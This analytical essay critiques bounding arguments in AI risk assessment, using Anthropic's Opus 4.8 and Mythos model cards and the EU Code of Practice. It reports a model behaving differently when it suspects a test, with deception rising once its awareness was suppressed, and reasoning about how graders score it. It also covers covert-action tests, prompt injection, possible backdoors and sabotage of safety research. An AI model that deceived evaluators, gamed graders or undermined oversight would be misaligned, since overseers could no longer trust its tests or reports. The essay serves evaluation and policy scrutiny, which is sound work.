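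The detailed scores fit that explanation. Of the three criteria that measure how well the fragments assemble, Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.8 on two (0.842 to 0.30 and 0.931 to 0.772) but much lower on the third (0.088 to 0.457). In June, the stronger Mythos 5 succeeded for only two pathogens, and Anthropic said it was not confident that differences on this test would carry over to the real world. So the test is probably a poor way to rank models. However, a faulty grader only undermines the evidence that Opus 4.8 was better at this task. It gives no reason to think Opus 4.8 was worse, which is what the bounding argument needs.

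The other exception is RNA prediction, in which a model ranks sequences by predicted performance. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation to the true order. Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview across all sequences. Anthropic judged that this difference didn't matter because a real team would make only the sequences at the top of the list. When Anthropic scored only the top 5%, Opus 4.8's ranking was no better than random.

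This is a sensible reason, but Anthropic appears to have added the new measure after seeing a result that counted against its argument. A developer that can choose a new measure whenever a weaker model does better will usually find one on which that model does worse. Anthropic kept the measure for Mythos 5, which is somewhat reassuring.

Both explanations are plausible, but the card doesn't examine the tests Opus 4.8 lost as it does the ones it won. Twelve days later, in the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic disclosed that tool errors it hadn't known about had affected some of Opus 4.8's biology tests. Tool errors usually lower a score, and a low score for the weaker model fits the bounding argument, so developers are less likely to recheck it. The corrections were very small, but a developer that checks only the weaker model's surprising wins will tend to underestimate that model.

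Anthropic offered no such explanation for Opus 4.8's clear lead over Mythos Preview in simulated influence campaigns. Mythos Preview can't serve as an upper limit for that risk.

### Was it at least as well behaved?

Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 behaved about as well as Mythos Preview, which it considered its best-aligned model. On two tests of covert action, Opus 4.8 avoided detection about as often as Opus 4.7 and far less often than Mythos Preview. The worst behaviour staff saw while trying out Opus 4.8 was also less concerning than the worst from Mythos Preview.

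These results are reliable only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. During training, Opus 4.8 reasoned more than earlier models about how a grader would score its work, and during testing it said more often that it might be in a test. Anthropic therefore repeated some tests while suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Deception and cooperation with misuse rose modestly, but self-preserving and power-seeking behaviour did not. The ordinary test results therefore probably make the model look slightly better behaved than it is, though there is no sign of a large hidden problem.

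Good behaviour also depends on whether a stranger can take control of the model. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that the model will follow them when it reads the text. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat easier to attack this way than Opus 4.7 in several settings. Anthropic reports that its safeguards remove this difference in practice.

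### Was it no more exposed?

The premise about exposure is false for Opus 4.8, because Anthropic sold that model to the public but gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Anthropic's assessment of the risk from misaligned actions by Mythos Preview covered six routes to serious harm, and general access to Opus 4.8 added two more.

The model could undermine research at another frontier AI company, for example by sabotaging safety work. It could also undermine decisions in a major government, by shaping the information officials see or by exploiting flaws in important systems.

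Anthropic judged these risks small because the model showed no consistent goals that would lead it to do such things, governments adopt new technology cautiously, and Anthropic's terms forbid other developers from using the model to build competing models. The company rated its ability to monitor these customers as only a weak protection. It also acknowledged that it can't fully rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an outsider has planted in the model.

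The terms of service also offer limited protection, because they don't stop customers who are willing to break them. Anthropic made this point in June, when it added classifiers to Fable 5 to detect work on frontier language models.

For the two new routes, Anthropic changed the reference model to Opus 4.7, previously its most capable model on general sale. It argued that Opus 4.8's gain over Opus 4.7 was too small to increase the risk significantly. Because Opus 4.8 was the more capable model, this is an argument from a small gain rather than a bounding argument, and it works only if the risk from Opus 4.7 was acceptable with some room to spare.

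No single reference model could have supported the whole argument. Mythos Preview was more capable than Opus 4.8 but far less widely available, while Opus 4.7 was just as widely available but less capable. Even together, these comparisons don't rule out that Opus 4.8 was riskier than both. To do that, Anthropic needed separate evidence about how much harm a model as capable as Opus 4.8 could do if it were available to the public.

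### How certain was the verdict on the stronger model?

A verdict on a stronger model carries over to a weaker one more easily if it concerns what the model can do, regardless of who uses it. In its verdict on novel weapons, for example, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview's reasoning was too limited to replace world-leading specialists. If a weaker model has the same limitations, selling it to more people doesn't remove them.

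For cyber attack, however, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview suitable for vetted partners but not for the public. Opus 4.8 is weaker but could still be too dangerous for general release, so its public release needed another justification, such as its classifiers.

Even a judgment about capability can be uncertain. Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model was near the threshold and, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

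The main reason for doubt was an exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist did better than every team with one. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

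This may mean that Mythos 5 made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge. But there were only six teams, and if the ranking were random, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. The exercise also had no teams working without the model, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate.

However, Mythos 5 rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans despite having noticed flaws in them. Anthropic treated weak open-ended thinking and poor strategic judgement as the main reasons the model fell short. Anthropic expects that better prompts and tools could reduce some other faults, such as invented citations. A verdict can therefore become outdated if users learn to get more out of the same model.

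Suppose a developer uses Mythos 5 as the upper limit for a later, weaker model. If the developer is 80% confident that Mythos 5 is below the threshold, and certain that the new model is no more capable, it can be at least 80% confident that the new model is below the threshold too. But the developer is never certain about the comparison. If each of the argument's four premises has a 10% chance of being wrong, the conclusion is only guaranteed to be at least 60% likely. The new model may still be safe if a premise is false, but the developer will need other evidence to show it.

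### Who can check the comparison?

Any researcher can buy access to Opus 4.8, but very few could test Mythos Preview. Most outsiders therefore have to trust Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.8 is no more capable than Mythos Preview. There are exceptions in cybersecurity, where AISI and ExploitBench both tested Mythos Preview.

Biology results are harder to check. Anthropic's partner keeps the RNA sequences and virus-shell data unpublished so that models can't learn them in training, which makes the results more trustworthy but prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. A developer could help by giving a few independent laboratories access to both models, because a bounding argument depends on the difference between them.

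### In defence of the method

Developers have a good reason to use the bounding argument. Specialists in biological weapons are scarce, and testing a model that is probably weaker leaves them less time to test one that is probably stronger. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran the plant exercise, a trial in which five three-person teams planned catastrophic biological scenarios, a trial with ten chemists, and several rounds of expert red teaming.

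Anthropic launched Mythos 5 twelve days after Opus 4.8. If it had also run the human exercises for Opus 4.8, it would probably have had to delay one of the launches or divide its experts between them. Most of the new risk came from Mythos 5, and the exercises did find signs of that risk.

Anthropic also recognised that no earlier verdict could set an upper limit on the risk of Mythos 5, because it was more capable than any model the company had assessed. The Mythos 5 card states that its conclusion on automated research does not rest on "a bound inherited from a more capable prior model", and Anthropic assessed the threshold again directly.

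This defence justifies testing a weaker model less, but it doesn't justify skipping human testing of skills on which the weaker model outperforms the stronger one. A cheaper compromise is to run the automated tests first and use people only to test the skills on which the weaker model matches or beats the stronger one. For Opus 4.8, that would have meant a small expert review of DNA screening and a study of influence campaigns, instead of a full set of trials.

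### Choosing the stronger model

The choice of reference model affects both how large a gain looks and whether the bounding argument applies. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced about ten times as many full exploits as Opus 4.8 but only a quarter more than Mythos Preview.

Mythos 5 was a huge advance for people who could use only generally available models, but a modest one for Project Glasswing partners who already had Mythos Preview. Which gain matters depends on who gets the new model. If a thief who had been using Opus 4.8 stole Mythos 5, the tenfold gain would matter.

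A developer that keeps a powerful model in reserve can also release a series of weaker ones without "advancing the capability frontier". Opus 4.8 advanced the frontier of what the public, including most potential attackers, could use, even though it did not advance Anthropic's own. The further ahead the reserved model is, the more publicly available models can improve before the company has to repeat its most demanding tests.

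### The European Union's version

The European Union has included a form of the bounding argument in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The relevant rules are in the part on the most advanced models, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

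The Code applies the argument separately to each *systemic risk*, its term for certain large-scale risks from these models. The systemic risks always include weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyber attack and harmful manipulation.

A company first needs a *safe reference model*. This model must either have been on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025, or the company must have fully assessed it, found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. The company must also know enough about the model's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. Under the Code, a company is assumed to know this about its own models. Finally, there must be no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

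The new model then counts as *similarly safe or safer* if it meets these conditions:

- The company doesn't foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher on any relevant benchmark of general ability or of the dangerous ability, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- The company knows of no difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other good reason to expect an increase.

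The Code also lets a company ignore minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Companies will often need this exception. Suppose a stronger model has an 85% chance of beating a weaker one on each of 20 independent tests. It will beat the weaker model on all 20 only about 4% of the time. Usually the weaker model will come out ahead on at least one test, and the company will have to decide whether that gain materially increases the risk.

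A model that qualifies frees the company from several duties.

| Duty | If the model qualifies |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside evaluators test the model | No longer applies |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | No longer applies |
| Publish a summary of the risk report, where this helps to assess or reduce risk | No longer applies |
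| Update the AI Office every six months on the company's most capable models | No longer applies if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Explain to the AI Office why both models meet the conditions | Still applies |

Siméon Campos (2025), founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, explains the purpose with an example in *The EU Code of Practice*. If a company trains large, medium and small models together, it can show that the largest is safe, apply similar safeguards to the others and do very little extra work on them. The example suits the argument well because the models are close relatives and the company plans to release all of them. Opus 4.8 is a harder case because its stronger reference model was not on general sale.

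### Would Opus 4.8 qualify?

Suppose Anthropic wanted to use Mythos Preview as the safe reference model. Mythos Preview came out after the Code, so it would need a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office would need to have received a report on it. Even if Anthropic had met these requirements, the result would differ from one risk to another.

| Systemic risk | Opus 4.8's scores | Main difficulty | Would it qualify? |
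|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Lower on most tests, with two exceptions that Anthropic discounts | General access, though with classifiers | Arguably |
| Cyber attack | Lower on all four tests in its card | Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview unsuitable for general release | Doubtful |
| Loss of control | Lower in general ability and in acting covertly | Two new routes to harm | Doubtful |
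| Harmful manipulation | Higher in both simulated influence campaigns | The scores themselves | Probably not |

The doubtful cases depend on how the AI Office would treat wider access. The condition about differences between the models mentions abilities, behaviour and safeguards, but not the number of users. Elsewhere, the Code lists a model's release strategy and number of users as possible risk sources, so a company that ignored a move from selected partners to the general public would be reading the rule too narrowly.

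Using Opus 4.7 as the reference would solve the problem of access, but Opus 4.8 without safeguards scored higher on most of the cyber tests. Anthropic would have to argue either that these gains were minor or that its safeguards prevented them from increasing the risk.

It is hard to tell whether any company has used the exemption, because companies explain their reasoning in a report to the AI Office and don't need to publish a summary for a model that qualifies. To help companies prepare, METR (2025) released a safety framework template that anyone can copy, with a section on similarly safe or safer models. The AI Office could make the exemption easier to scrutinise by naming the models that use it and the reference models they are compared with.

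Another rule exempts a model from the Code's security requirements if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The stronger model doesn't have to be safe for this exemption to apply. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing something worse than what is already free.

### How small steps can add up

In a chain of strict bounding arguments, each new model is no more capable than the one before, so the last is no more capable than the first. If a developer instead accepts "about the same" or "only slightly better", small gains can add up over successive models.

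Chance can hide small increases in capability. Suppose a developer gives each model 250 independent trials of a task on which models succeed about half the time. A difference of less than about 9 percentage points between two models could easily be chance. If each new model is 6 points better than the last, every comparison may show no clear difference, but the fifth new model will be 30 points better than the original. A developer that compared each model with the original would probably notice the increase by the second release, when the difference reached 12 points.

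Risk can also build up through changes in how models are deployed. A company might widen access to one model, relax the safeguards on the next and give the one after that more powerful tools. Each change might be acceptable by itself, but the last model could be far more dangerous than the only one the company had fully assessed.

Medical device regulation in the United States shows how a chain of comparisons can form. Under the 510(k) process, a manufacturer can get permission to sell many kinds of device by showing that a new one is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way, and some chains go back to devices sold before the system began in 1976.

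US regulators used this process in 2005 to clear the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy, without requiring a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010 because unusually many patients had needed a second operation. The case shows that a device can be similar enough to its predecessors to satisfy a regulator and still do serious harm. It doesn't show how often the process fails, and a trial might have missed the problem too.

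The comparison with AI is imperfect because a medical device only has to be equivalent to its predicate, while the bounding argument has a stricter requirement, that the new model be no more capable than the old one. But a standard of "not significantly more capable" is much closer to the medical one.

The EU's Code limits drift by requiring the reference model to have had a full assessment, unless it came out before the Code. A model that skipped part of its assessment under the exemption apparently can't become the reference for the next one, so each exempt model is only one step from a fully assessed model. Anthropic also took only one step when it compared Opus 4.8's biological capabilities with those of Mythos Preview. For its argument about other AI developers and governments, Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with the previous model on general sale, which leaves more room for drift. If it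 judges each later model the same way, it could approve a long series of small gains.

Relying on a stronger model's assessment even once can spread an error. When Fable 5's classifiers blocked a biology request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.8 and novel weapons rested largely on its tests of Mythos Preview. If those tests had missed something important, the mistake could have affected all three models.

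Under the Code, a company whose reference model loses its status has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped. That is a long time at the current pace of releases. Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 as its newest Opus model after 57 days, so the deadline could have passed long after most customers had stopped using it. But Opus 4.8 was still answering blocked cyber requests in November, and a late assessment would still have been useful for those.
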